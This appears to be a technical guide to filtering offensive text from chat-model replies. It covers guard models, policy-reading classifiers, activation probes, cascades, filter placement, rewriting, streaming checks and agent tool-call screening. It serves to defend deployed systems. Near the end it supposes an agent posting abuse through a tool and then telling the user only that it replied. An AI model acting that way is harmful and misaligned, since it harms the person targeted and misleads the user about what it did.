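Replies matter more than prompts for a filter meant to catch offensive text that a tuned model still writes. A filter's score on prompts is a poor guide to choosing one, since PolyGuard did best on prompts but second worst on replies. Size is also a poor guide, since the largest guard model came last in both averages.

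The benchmarks cover all kinds of harm, so they don't show which guard is best at recognising hate or harassment. Zaratiana and colleagues work for Fastino Labs, which makes GLiGuard, and they chose its decision rule partly based on results from these benchmarks. That choice raised GLiGuard's average on prompts by 0.7 points and left its average on replies unchanged. GLiGuard's weak XSTest score suggests it reacts too readily to alarming words, a problem its makers acknowledge.

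GLiGuard's main advantage is speed. On one data-centre graphics chip, it took 26 milliseconds to check a text of 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426. Most guards write their verdict one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the whole model. GLiGuard processes the text once and scores every category together. ShieldGemma, despite its size, took only 85 milliseconds because its verdict is a single "Yes" or "No".

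A guard with built-in categories is hard to adapt to a company's own rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, ran Llama Guard 4 on posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, of which people judged 2.7% unsafe, it flagged 11.5% and had an F1 of 0.14. When the researchers replaced its categories with Bluesky's policy, its F1 rose to 0.24, but the general-purpose model Meta built it from reached 0.44 with the same policy. Shieldstral, a newer guard designed to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts and also did worse than its base model. Many of the posts included images, and Meta trained Llama Guard for conversations with chatbots, so it may do better in a chat product. Still, a developer should compare any guard with an ordinary language model given the same policy before assuming the guard is better.

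### Models that apply a written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two reasoning models that anyone can download and run, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each model takes a policy and the content to classify, and returns a verdict with the reasoning behind it. Because the policy is sent with each request, a developer who wants to let the bot quote slurs in history answers can edit a paragraph of the policy and have the new rule in force the same day.

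The models are a public version of an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching human experts' verdicts. The method resembles deliberative alignment, except that the model learns to judge other text against the policy instead of following the policy in its own replies.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results on three tests. The first, ToxicChat, consists of messages that people sent to an open-source chatbot. The second is a 2022 dataset released with an early moderation classifier. The third is an internal test that gives the model several policies at once and counts its answer as correct only if it is right about all of them.

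| Model | ToxicChat (F1) | 2022 moderation set (F1) | Right on every policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3% | 82.9% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9% | 82.9% | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner | 81.3% | 82.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 81.0% | 79.8% | 43.2% |

The small model did as well as the large one on the two public sets, so the large one may not be worth paying for when the policy is simple. The ToxicChat figures measure how well the models classify users' messages, so they are weaker evidence about an output filter, which has to detect a tuned model's much rarer and probably subtler failures.

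OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly for complex risks. It also says that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to apply to all of a platform's content. In some recent launches, OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning. It often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are in practice.

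The wording of the policy affects accuracy. The user guide recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short borderline examples. It also recommends avoiding words like "generally" and "usually", and stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. OpenAI's early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens is the best length, though the model can handle policies of around 10,000 tokens. Adding more policies to the same prompt makes the model slightly less accurate.

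Majumdar and colleagues had more success with a long policy. They gave general-purpose models either Bluesky's category names and definitions or a full policy of about 3,000 words. The full policy roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, mainly because the models flagged fewer harmless posts. For the best model, examples of past moderation decisions worked about as well as the full policy. But Gemma 4, an open model from Google, could check only about 10 posts a minute with examples, compared with 49 with the full policy. The best length evidently depends on the model, so a developer has to test both a short and a long version.

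These models have particular trouble with exceptions to rules. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 1,000 conversations and matching policies, then asked various systems to list every rule that a conversation broke. The topics included sexual content and discrimination, but also fraud and privacy. When the rules were independent, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard gave exactly the right list in 38.6% of cases. When some rules made exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, its score fell to 2.0%. The score of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, fell less steeply, from 54.0% to 35.3%.

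This is much harder than deciding whether to block a reply, for which one broken rule is enough. It still matters for offensive text, because a workable hate-speech policy consists largely of exceptions, such as those for quotation, classification and history. Zhang and colleagues found that checking one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions attached, raised the larger model's exact matches from 2.0% to 42.3% on the policies with exceptions. Those policies averaged 29 rules, however, and a separate call for each would be very expensive. A developer with only a few rules could afford it more easily.

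The reasoning in the output helps a reviewer see which rule the model applied and spot badly worded rules, but it isn't a reliable record of why the model reached its verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain made-up content, including statements that don't reflect the policy the model was given.

### Probes

A *probe* is cheap to run, but only a company that operates the chat model itself can use one. As the chat model processes each token, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

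p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

Here h_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the same function that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. The chat model has already computed the activations to write its reply, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

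Training a probe to work while the reply is still being written raises a difficulty, because each training label covers a whole exchange. Two replies might open with the same polite sentence and then diverge, one into a useful answer and the other into abuse. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half for the shared opening, although nothing is wrong with it. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving each token a weight in the training loss:

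weight of token t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_k)

where z_t is the probe's raw score at token t, before σ, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange. Tokens that the probe already considers suspicious get most of the weight, and the harmless opening counts for little. The researchers also averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd spike couldn't condemn an entire reply.

This probe was built to detect dangerous scientific information, which usually takes several sentences to convey. Averaging over a window of text could be a disadvantage for detecting offensive text, where the problem may be a single slur. A developer might need a shorter window, or a word list alongside the probe.

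Unlike a separate classifier, a probe also depends on a particular model's activations. If the developer retrains the chat model to repair its refusals, the activations can change meaning, and the probe then needs testing and perhaps retraining too.

### Cascades

In a *cascade*, a cheap filter checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, then

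average cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂

The first stage should have a low threshold for flagging replies. This causes more false alarms, but a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a blocked reply. Misses are more serious because the second stage never receives the replies that the first one doesn't flag.

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic researchers described in January 2026, is the best-documented example. It targets information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not offensive text, but its design and running costs are relevant to any filter. A probe monitors every exchange as the chat model writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. An ensemble of the two then decides, using a weighted average of their raw scores:

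z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Anthropic tested the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the ensemble for a second check, and the ensemble cleared about 99% of those exchanges. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

The formula for average compute accounts for most of the savings. In an earlier version, the first stage was a separate classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With the second stage's compute, c₂, set to 1, the average was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, more than three quarters of it from the first stage. Replacing that stage with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalating 5.5% of traffic lowers the average to about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth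 of the earlier figure, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged. The two rates are probably close, because very few people ask about nerve agents. Neither source gives the share of flags that were correct.

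The second stage saved money and also improved accuracy. The probe and the external classifier gave less similar scores than two external classifiers did, so the probe and the classifier could correct some of each other's mistakes. If the same holds for offensive text, a probe and a text classifier would make a better pair than two similar guards.

OpenAI also uses cascades for biology and self-harm, where small classifiers pick out content on the topic and Safety Reasoner reviews it. A cascade for offensive text would probably escalate more than 5.5% of traffic, and so save less, because insults, sex and violence come up in ordinary conversation and fiction far more often than weapons do.

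### Why the same words need different verdicts

The reply "I completely agree" is harmless after a remark about the weather and offensive after a racist one. A filter that receives only the reply can't distinguish the two cases. An output filter for offensive text therefore needs the user's message as well as the reply, and Anthropic's second-stage classifier uses both.

Context can also make ugly words acceptable. A reply may quote a slur to explain it, have a fictional villain say one, or repeat an insult to rebut it, which researchers call counter-speech. Even strong models get this wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes matched the words of a statement and treated it as the chatbot's own view, even though the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it.

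Reclaimed slurs are even harder to judge, because members of a group sometimes use a slur against that group with pride or affection, while the same sentence from an outsider would be abuse. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how four moderation systems and four general-purpose models handle reclaimed slurs, using 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the group targeted by the slur had labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory.

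Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. Most did worst on the n-word, where nearly all scored below zero. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time, and almost none of the systems beat that.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but that result overstates its faults, since its makers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot and the posts weren't requests. Llama Guard 3's results are more telling, because it often flagged reclaimed posts even though its written definition of hate covers text that demeans or dehumanises people, which reclaimed use doesn't do. So a developer can't assume that a guard's decisions will match its written definitions.

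Adding an exception to the policy helped less than one might expect. When Chance and Chang added to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average violation score fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed ones and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Some of the improvement came from flagging less of everything, so the filter would also miss more abuse. Among the models that produced explanations, those given definitions repeated their wording whatever the verdict, so an explanation that cites the policy is weak evidence that the model has applied it properly.

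In a chat product, this problem arises mostly when filtering users' messages. A gay user may describe himself with a reclaimed word, and blocking his message would be insulting. The chat model doesn't belong to a group that has reclaimed such a word, so a developer can reasonably apply a stricter rule to words the model uses in its own voice, while allowing exceptions for quotation and fiction.

### Errors by dialect, identity and language

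*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the first studies to measure dialect bias, which tested classifiers trained on Twitter posts. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that such classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the labels, because annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. The same year, Thomas Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five different datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

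In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (November 2025) still found the problem in toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier. On average, it gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high as those for text in Standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. Because these are ratios of average scores, they don't show how many more harmless messages a product would block. The difference might be small if both averages are far below the blocking threshold, but it could be very large if the threshold falls between the scores of typical messages in the two dialects. The result also comes from a single independent researcher and an older type of classifier. Chance and Chang's results suggest that newer guards have related problems, although they tested reclaimed slurs rather than the dialect as a whole.

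A tuned model may share a filter's biases instead of compensating for them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language than on what they call White Mainstream English. The reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American Language and favoured replies in White Mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. A chat model trained on such rewards may learn to avoid the dialect, and a filter with a similar bias may then block some of its speakers' messages, compounding the harm to the same users.

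Errors also vary with the group a text is about. Becker and colleagues found that most of their classifiers wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. Google's Perspective, a toxicity classifier that the company has since deprecated, correctly flagged 87 hateful texts in this group and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. One example they give of these errors is a harmless text that ends with "I'm glad I'm gay." The researchers attribute the pattern at least partly to their thresholds, which they had chosen for the best overall F1, because it didn't appear when they repeated the analysis on the original study's results. Many developers choose thresholds the same way, so their filters may make similar errors.

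Large language models also classify hate speech better for some groups than for others. When Becker and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini's hate speech labels with human labels, its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians but about 0.76 for texts about Black people and 0.75 for texts about Asian people, a gap that an average across groups would hide.

There is less evidence about how well filters work in different languages. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists seven languages that Meta added to Llama Guard 3: French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. PolyGuard covers 17. A filter may not be equally accurate in every language it covers, and Becker and colleagues cite a study of Southeast Asian languages in which hate-speech detectors kept failing on slang and implied hatred. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but only on general-knowledge questions. At its highest reasoning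 setting, the larger model answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. It will probably also judge insults less accurately in Yoruba, but OpenAI didn't measure that. A developer with Yoruba-speaking users would need to collect and label Yoruba messages to test the filter before relying on it.

### Matching the filter to the product

Most products have more than one of the needs below. For instance, a company with heavy traffic and frequently changing rules could put a small classifier in front of a model that reads the policy.

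| Main need | Suitable filter | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict within tens of milliseconds | Small trained classifier, or a probe if the company runs the chat model itself | Neither gives reasons, and a probe may need retraining with the chat model |
| A few words that must never appear | Word list | Misses respellings and any abuse without a listed word |
| High accuracy under stable rules, with tens of thousands of labels available | Trained classifier | Needs retraining when the rules change |
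| A working filter with no labelled training data and standard rules | Ready-made guard model | Built-in categories may not fit the company's policy |
| Rules that change often | Model that applies a written policy | Slow and costly, and unreliable when rules have many exceptions |
| Reasons that a human reviewer can check | Model that applies a written policy, or a guard that explains its verdicts | The stated reasons may not be the real ones |
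| Careful judgment across heavy traffic | Cascade | Can't recover what the first stage misses |

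## Where to screen and what to do with a flagged reply

Developers have to choose whether a filter checks the user's message, the model's reply or both, and what the product does when the filter flags one. In one experiment, moving a filter from the user's message to the model's reply raised the share of conversations that ended in a useful answer from 48% to 86%, but it also let more harmful replies through.

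### Checking the message, the reply or both

An input filter can stop a message before the model has written anything, which saves the cost of a reply. OpenAI suggests in a how-to notebook that developers save time by starting the check and the reply together, and cancelling the reply if the check flags the message. The user then hardly notices the check, but the developer pays for any text the model wrote before the reply was cancelled.

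An input filter is limited because it has to predict the reply from the user's message. One of OpenAI's test prompts asks for a detailed description of a scene from a violent film. The prompt passes the input filter, but the output filter flags the reply. An input filter can also block too much, as when a user repeats a racist claim and blocking the message prevents what may have been a good rebuttal.

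An output filter checks the reply itself, so it can allow a rebuttal of an offensive message and catch an offensive reply to an innocent one. But the company pays to generate every reply, and the user either waits for the check or reads unchecked text. Using both input and output filters catches more offensive replies than using either alone, since a reply has to get past two checks. It also produces more false alarms, because either filter can stop a harmless conversation.

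### The same filter in different places

Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*. The team came from Microsoft and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from harmless to severe. The researchers sent 289 of them to GPT-4 and 961 to GPT-5.1, without a system prompt or an external filter. People rated the severity of every prompt and reply, and a text counted as harmful if they rated it medium or high in any category. The researchers then ran Microsoft's Azure filter over the prompts and replies, with the same cut-off, and worked out what users would have received under each arrangement.

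They judged the arrangements by two measures:

Usefulness = harmless, relevant replies shown / all conversations

Harmful Exposure = harmful replies shown / all conversations

A refusal counts as relevant if it responds to what the user asked, for example by explaining what is wrong with the request and offering something else. A stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request" doesn't count, and a blocked conversation doesn't either, whatever the block message contains.

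| Arrangement | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure | Conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% |
| Input filter only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% |
| Output filter only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% |
| Both filters | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% |
| Output filter with rewriting | 95.04% | 2.40% | 0.24% |

Hu and colleagues explain the gap between input and output filtering by noting that the tuned model, with no filter, already gave harmless replies to 94% of the 618 harmful prompts. An input filter discards most of those harmless replies, while an output filter only has to catch the remaining harmful ones. Nine of the 46 harmful replies followed harmless prompts, and an input filter that judges such prompts correctly will let the replies through. In one case, GPT-4 responded to a neutral sentence about the history of the thumbscrew by describing in detail how the device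 crushes fingers.

However, the Usefulness figures make input filtering look worse than many users would find it. The study's counts imply that 581 of the 622 conversations the input filter blocked began with a harmful prompt. Of the 632 harmless prompts, the input filter blocked 41 and the output filter 26, a much smaller difference. Most of the lost usefulness therefore comes from answering harmful prompts with a stock reply instead of a thoughtful one. A company that only wants to turn abusive users away may not mind that loss. It matters more if users want to discuss hateful claims they have heard or ask frank questions about sex.

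Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, reached a similar conclusion about models that handle images as well as text. They argue that input-side guards block too much because they don't account for the model's ability to refuse or give a warning. In the model they studied, harmless and harmful requests produced clearly different activations, so they were fairly easy to tell apart. Predicting which harmful requests will get a harmful answer is harder. Their classifier uses the activations to make this prediction before the reply is complete, treating refusals and warnings as safe. Such a probe could offer some of the speed of an input filter with fewer unnecessary blocks.

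### Choosing a placement from a ceiling on exposure

No arrangement is best on both measures, so Hu and colleagues propose that the developer first set a ceiling on Harmful Exposure, then pick the most useful arrangement that stays under it.

Suppose the ceiling on harmful replies is 2%, and the product can only block, not rewrite. The output filter alone exceeds that, at 2.40%. The input filter alone and both filters together qualify, and the input filter alone has the higher Usefulness, at 47.84%. If the developer raises the ceiling to 2.5%, the output filter alone also qualifies, and Usefulness rises to 85.68%. In the 1,250 test conversations, that adds 473 useful replies and 14 harmful ones, or about 34 useful replies for each harmful one. With a ceiling of 1%, only both filters together would qualify, and below 0.96% no arrangement would.

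The calculation depends on small numbers of replies. The output filter's exposure of 2.40% is 30 replies, and the study's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.69% to 3.41%, so the filter might fall below a 2% ceiling in a second test. The evidence for a difference between the input filter alone and both filters together is even weaker, because their results differ by only four replies. A developer whose ceiling is close to a measured value needs a larger test.

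To test whether the order held elsewhere, the researchers repeated the comparison with 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat. They generated new replies with GPT-5, filtered them with a small public classifier, and this time had language models judge the results.

| Arrangement | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Input filter only | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Output filter only | 92.55% | 0.62% |
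| Both filters | 83.20% | 0.19% |
| Output filter with rewriting | 95.99% | 0.62% |

The order is the same, but the gap in Usefulness between input and output filtering shrinks from 38 points to 8, mainly because only about 13% of these prompts are toxic. About half of the prompts came from the classifier's training data, which could have made it look better than it is, but leaving them out didn't change the order. The differences should be even smaller in ordinary traffic, and a replay of Microsoft's production traffic suggested that they are.

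The percentages in the first table therefore describe a deliberately difficult collection of prompts, about half of them harmful. A developer can't use them as forecasts, and a 2% ceiling on that collection would correspond to a much lower rate among real users. Both tests also used single messages rather than whole conversations, so they leave out abuse that builds up over several turns, and the first test was entirely in English. Each test used the same filter in every position, and both filters suit short, prompt-like text better than long replies, so a filter built for replies might improve the output filtering results.

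### Blocking, changing the subject and trying again

The simplest response to a flag is a fixed message. OpenAI's sample code returns a request to rephrase when the input is flagged, and an apology for not being permitted to answer when the output is flagged. The difference makes sense because users can reword their own messages but can't control the model's reply. A user whose innocent question set off a false alarm shouldn't get a message that blames them.

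*Output guardrails* (2024) records how the developers of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the British government's website, decided in July 2024 to screen its answers. Red-team testers, whose job is to provoke failures, had found problems that the developers didn't think they could solve by rewording the model's instructions. In the 2024 design, GPT-4o checks each answer against all the rules in one call. Separate calls for each rule would have been easier to inspect but slower and more expensive. The developers considered telling users which rule an answer had broken, but chose a fixed, general message instead. A specific message helps honest users understand what happened, but it also helps people looking for gaps in the filter. The developers worried about false positives, which they planned to measure in the live service, and would accept some misses during a closed pilot.

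Changing the subject, as Xu and colleagues' chatbot did in 2020, keeps a casual conversation going without repeating anything offensive. It would be strange from a customer-service bot or a writing assistant, because the user has a task to finish and may think the bot is malfunctioning.

The product can also discard the reply and ask the tuned model for another. This is attractive because a model that writes an offensive reply once will often write a harmless one on the next try. But each new attempt is also another chance for an offensive reply to get past the filter. Let p be the probability that a reply to a particular prompt is offensive, r the filter's recall, and f the share of harmless replies that it flags. With one retry after a flag, the probability of showing an offensive reply is

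p(1 − r) × [1 + pr + (1 − p)f]

The part before the brackets is the probability with no retry. The part inside adds the chance that the first reply is flagged and the product tries again. In an invented example, a filter catches 80% of offensive replies and flags 1% of harmless ones, and is assumed to be equally accurate on both attempts. For a prompt that gets an offensive reply once in a thousand tries, the retry raises exposure by a negligible amount, about 1% of its original value. For a prompt that gets one 30% of the time, exposure rises from 6% to about 7.5%, while the share of attempts that end in a block falls from about 25% to 6%. These results suggest allowing one retry and then blocking, because repeated flags are a sign that the prompt is the problem.

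### Rewriting the reply and checking it again

Rewriting has the same aim as safe completions, but a separate component does the work after the tuned model has finished. In the version that Hu and colleagues selected, the user receives an unflagged reply as usual. When the filter flags a reply, the product takes these steps:

1. A probe on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, reads the user's prompt and decides whether the new reply should refuse or attempt a safe answer.
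2. Other probes identify the topic, which determines the instructions for the rewrite.
3. Qwen3-4B writes the new reply.
4. The original filter checks it. If it passes, the user receives it. If not, the product blocks it and doesn't try again.

In the 1,250-prompt test, the filter flagged 120 replies. After rewriting, 117 of them passed the second check, and people judged them all harmless and relevant. Rewriting raised Usefulness from 85.68% to 95.04%. This was slightly higher than with no filter, because some harmful replies became acceptable. Harmful Exposure stayed at 2.40% because the filter had never flagged the 30 harmful replies that reached the user.

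Rewriting a flagged reply usually meant replacing it with a refusal written for that prompt, rather than a cleaned-up answer. The probes sent 83 of the 120 flagged replies down the refusal path and 37 down the other, so at least 80 of the 117 recovered conversations ended in such a refusal. Under the study's definitions, these refusals can be useful and a fixed block message can't, so much of the improvement comes from refusing more considerately. That is still worth having. A team without the resources for a rewriting system could get part of the benefit by writing better block messages for each category of harm, although the study's measure wouldn't count this as an improvement.

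The perfect safety record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people had judged 104 of the 120 flagged replies harmless before they were rewritten. The second check adds limited assurance because it uses the same filter as the first. The way the rewriter was tuned may make this worse. An automatic procedure tried different instructions and kept those that scored best. In the ToxicChat version, passing the filter made up 60% of the score, relevance 30% and an independent judgment of harmlessness 10%, with heavy penalties for reliably harmful text. This scoring strongly favors rewrites that avoid whatever sets off the filter, which isn't always what makes a reply offensive. Human reviewers found no harmful rewrites in the first test, but developers who copy the method should have people or a different filter check a sample.

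Two examples from the study show how rewriting can lose information. In the first, a user asked about dating apps for people with particular sexual interests. The original reply named several apps and explained how they differed. The rewrite referred to "alternative lifestyles", named no apps, and kept the advice on privacy and meeting in public places. The human reviewers still counted it as relevant. In the second, a user claimed that Hindus are unintelligent, and the model replied with a detailed rebuttal. The filter flagged this harmless reply, and the system replaced it with a short refusal that cited its policy and suggested looking at evidence on education and opportunity. Measured usefulness doesn't fall in either case, although both users received a poorer answer.

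The most serious losses concerned self-harm, which isn't offensive text but passed through the same system. Some original replies gave a crisis line number that the rewrites left out. Hu and colleagues don't know how often this happened, because their records don't include the number of relevant cases. In the 109 examples they reviewed, rewriting cut the refusals from an average of 326 words to 61, which left little room for such details. A developer can protect crisis line numbers by adding them to the final message with ordinary code, so the rewriter can't remove them.

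Rewriting with probes took 0.47 seconds on average, including 0.06 seconds for routing. When two calls to the language model GPT-5-mini did the routing instead, the average was 13.8 seconds, with similar results for users. Using GPT-5 to write the new replies took more than 17 seconds even with probes. These times exclude generating the original reply and running both filter checks. A call to the Azure filter averaged between one and two seconds in the researchers' set-up, mostly because of the network, so the second check may take longer than the rewriting. Only users whose replies are flagged have to wait for a rewrite, and fewer than one in ten replies were flagged even on these prompts.

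### Screening a reply while the model is writing it

Most chat products *stream* their replies, displaying the words as the model produces them. Output filtering interferes with this. The GPT-5 replies in the ToxicChat test averaged 438 words, or roughly 580 tokens. At 80 tokens a second, a user would see nothing for about seven seconds before a filter could start checking the complete reply. Developers can accept that delay, release the text in checked pieces, or display it at once and remove it if the filter flags it.

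Cloud providers offer the last two as settings. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode, which holds text back until the filter has checked it, for regulated industries and for applications that can't remove text after displaying it. The alternative is an asynchronous filter, which checks text that the application has already received. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters (around 170 words) of the offending passage, and the application then has to take the text down. A user could read several insults before they disappear. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar choice on Amazon's cloud service, which also holds text back by default.

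Retraction works poorly for offensive text because an insult has done its harm once the user has read it, and a voice assistant can't take back a sentence it has spoken. Retraction can be more useful for dangerous instructions, since removing them halfway may keep the user from getting the part that matters. Asynchronous filtering makes more sense in a tool for professionals who are unlikely to be shocked, or where the tuned model very rarely produces offensive text and speed matters a lot.

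#### Checking text in pieces

The size of the pieces affects both delay and accuracy. Agents on Amazon's service apply the filter every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, and larger intervals mean fewer checks. In Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs*, the application can either send each batch of N characters separately or use a sliding window that includes some earlier text in each check. Separate batches are simpler, but an insult may be split between two of them, and neither half may look offensive. A sliding window avoids this unless the parts of the insult are too far apart to fit in it.

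Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, addresses this problem for fixed patterns, the streaming equivalent of a word list. Each rule consists of two patterns, and the monitor stops the stream when both have appeared. It records how far each match has progressed, so it can detect patterns any distance apart without rereading the reply. It withholds the piece of text that completes the match, because text can't be recalled once released. In 101,653 test cases, it always stopped at the same point as a monitor that rescanned everything. On a text of 16,384 characters arriving 64 at a time, it took 30 milliseconds, compared with 97 for rescanning.

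Even exact matching can stop a harmless reply when text is streamed. Suppose a rule looks for the word "ass" and one other pattern, which has already appeared, and a piece of text ends after the first three letters of "assistant". Frost's monitor treats the end of the text so far as the end of a word, so it will stop the reply. Releasing only whole words would prevent this. Otherwise the method has the same limits as any word list.

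#### Judging an unfinished reply

A filter that judges meaning has less context when a reply is unfinished, and it must judge the same reply many times. Suppose it checks a harmless reply 16 times, with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the errors were independent, it would stop about 7.7% of harmless replies, since 1 − 0.995¹⁶ ≈ 0.077. In practice the errors are related because each check covers most of the same text, but more checks still mean more chances for a false alarm.

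*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both difficulties by checking after each sentence and training a guard on partial replies. The system displays a sentence only after the guard has approved the text up to that point. The chat model writes the next sentence during the check, so the user rarely has to wait. The researchers estimated the delay for an average reply of 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. Pausing the chat model for every check would add 576 milliseconds (16 × 36). Running both at once adds only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, because the chat model takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write a ten-token piece, so each check finishes before the next piece is ready.

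Averaged over five sets of test conversations, the guard flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. The test sets consist largely of sensitive material, so this false-alarm rate may not apply to ordinary traffic, where it would be unacceptable. Training on partial text evidently reduces false alarms. On the researchers' own test set, Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to judge complete messages, flagged 59% of safe replies at some point, and WildGuard flagged 45%. A developer who runs a guard designed for complete replies on fragments may therefore get far more false alarms than its published scores suggest.

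Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a guard to estimate where a reply is heading. For each partial reply in the training data, they had four language models write four continuations each, and scored every finished version with an existing guard. The average of those 16 scores became the target:

risk of a partial reply = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) / 16

An opening like "The" gets a low target even if the original reply became harmful, because most continuations are harmless. An opening that nearly always leads to harmful text gets a high target, even if nothing harmful has appeared yet.

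Of 813 unsafe replies, the largest version of this guard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged 89.9% by the end of that sentence and missed 7.9%. Both had a false-alarm rate of about 4.5% on XSTest replies. The unsafe sentence was the first one in 91% of the test cases, so the test provides little evidence about replies that start well and become unsafe later. Flagging a reply by the end of the sentence can also be too late. If the slur is the third word and the product displays each word as it is generated, the user has already read it. The guards take only 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, so a product could hold back one sentence with little downside.

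Another way to limit false alarms is to have a second model check a flag before the stream is stopped. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that stops at "how to overdose" when the sentence is about preventing overdoses. The same could easily happen to a reply that quotes a slur to explain it. The paper's system uses a small streaming guard to check each token. When the guard flags one, a second model predicts how the reply will continue, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The system stops the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

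On four sets of harmless but sensitive prompts answered by GPT-4o, the unmodified streaming guard had an average over-refusal rate of 28.4%, compared with 17.1% for a guard of the same size that read the complete reply. The two-step system reduced the rate to 7.2%. Removing the second step raised it to 28.7%, so that step accounts for nearly all the improvement. Wang and colleagues let the chat model keep writing while the second model reasons. A product that uses the method for offensive text should hide the new text until the second model decides, or the user may read the passage still under review.

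### Agents need a check before they act

An agent can do harm without showing the user anything offensive. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a critic on social media. The agent posts an abusive reply through a tool, then tells the user that it has replied. A filter on that final message finds nothing wrong, and the abuse is already public. Hu and colleagues point out that a check on the final message may come after such side effects, so agents need checks on the input or on the action itself.

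When a model posts through a tool, the best place to screen for offensive text is usually the tool call, after the model writes the post and before it is sent. The filter should receive the exact text, the user's request and the intended audience, since a joke between friends may be harassment when addressed to a stranger. Delay matters less than in a conversation because nobody is watching the words appear. The product can therefore wait for the complete text and use a slower, more accurate filter. It can also have the model rewrite the post or ask the user to approve it. If the product changes the wording, it should show the user the new version before posting it, because it will appear under the user's name.

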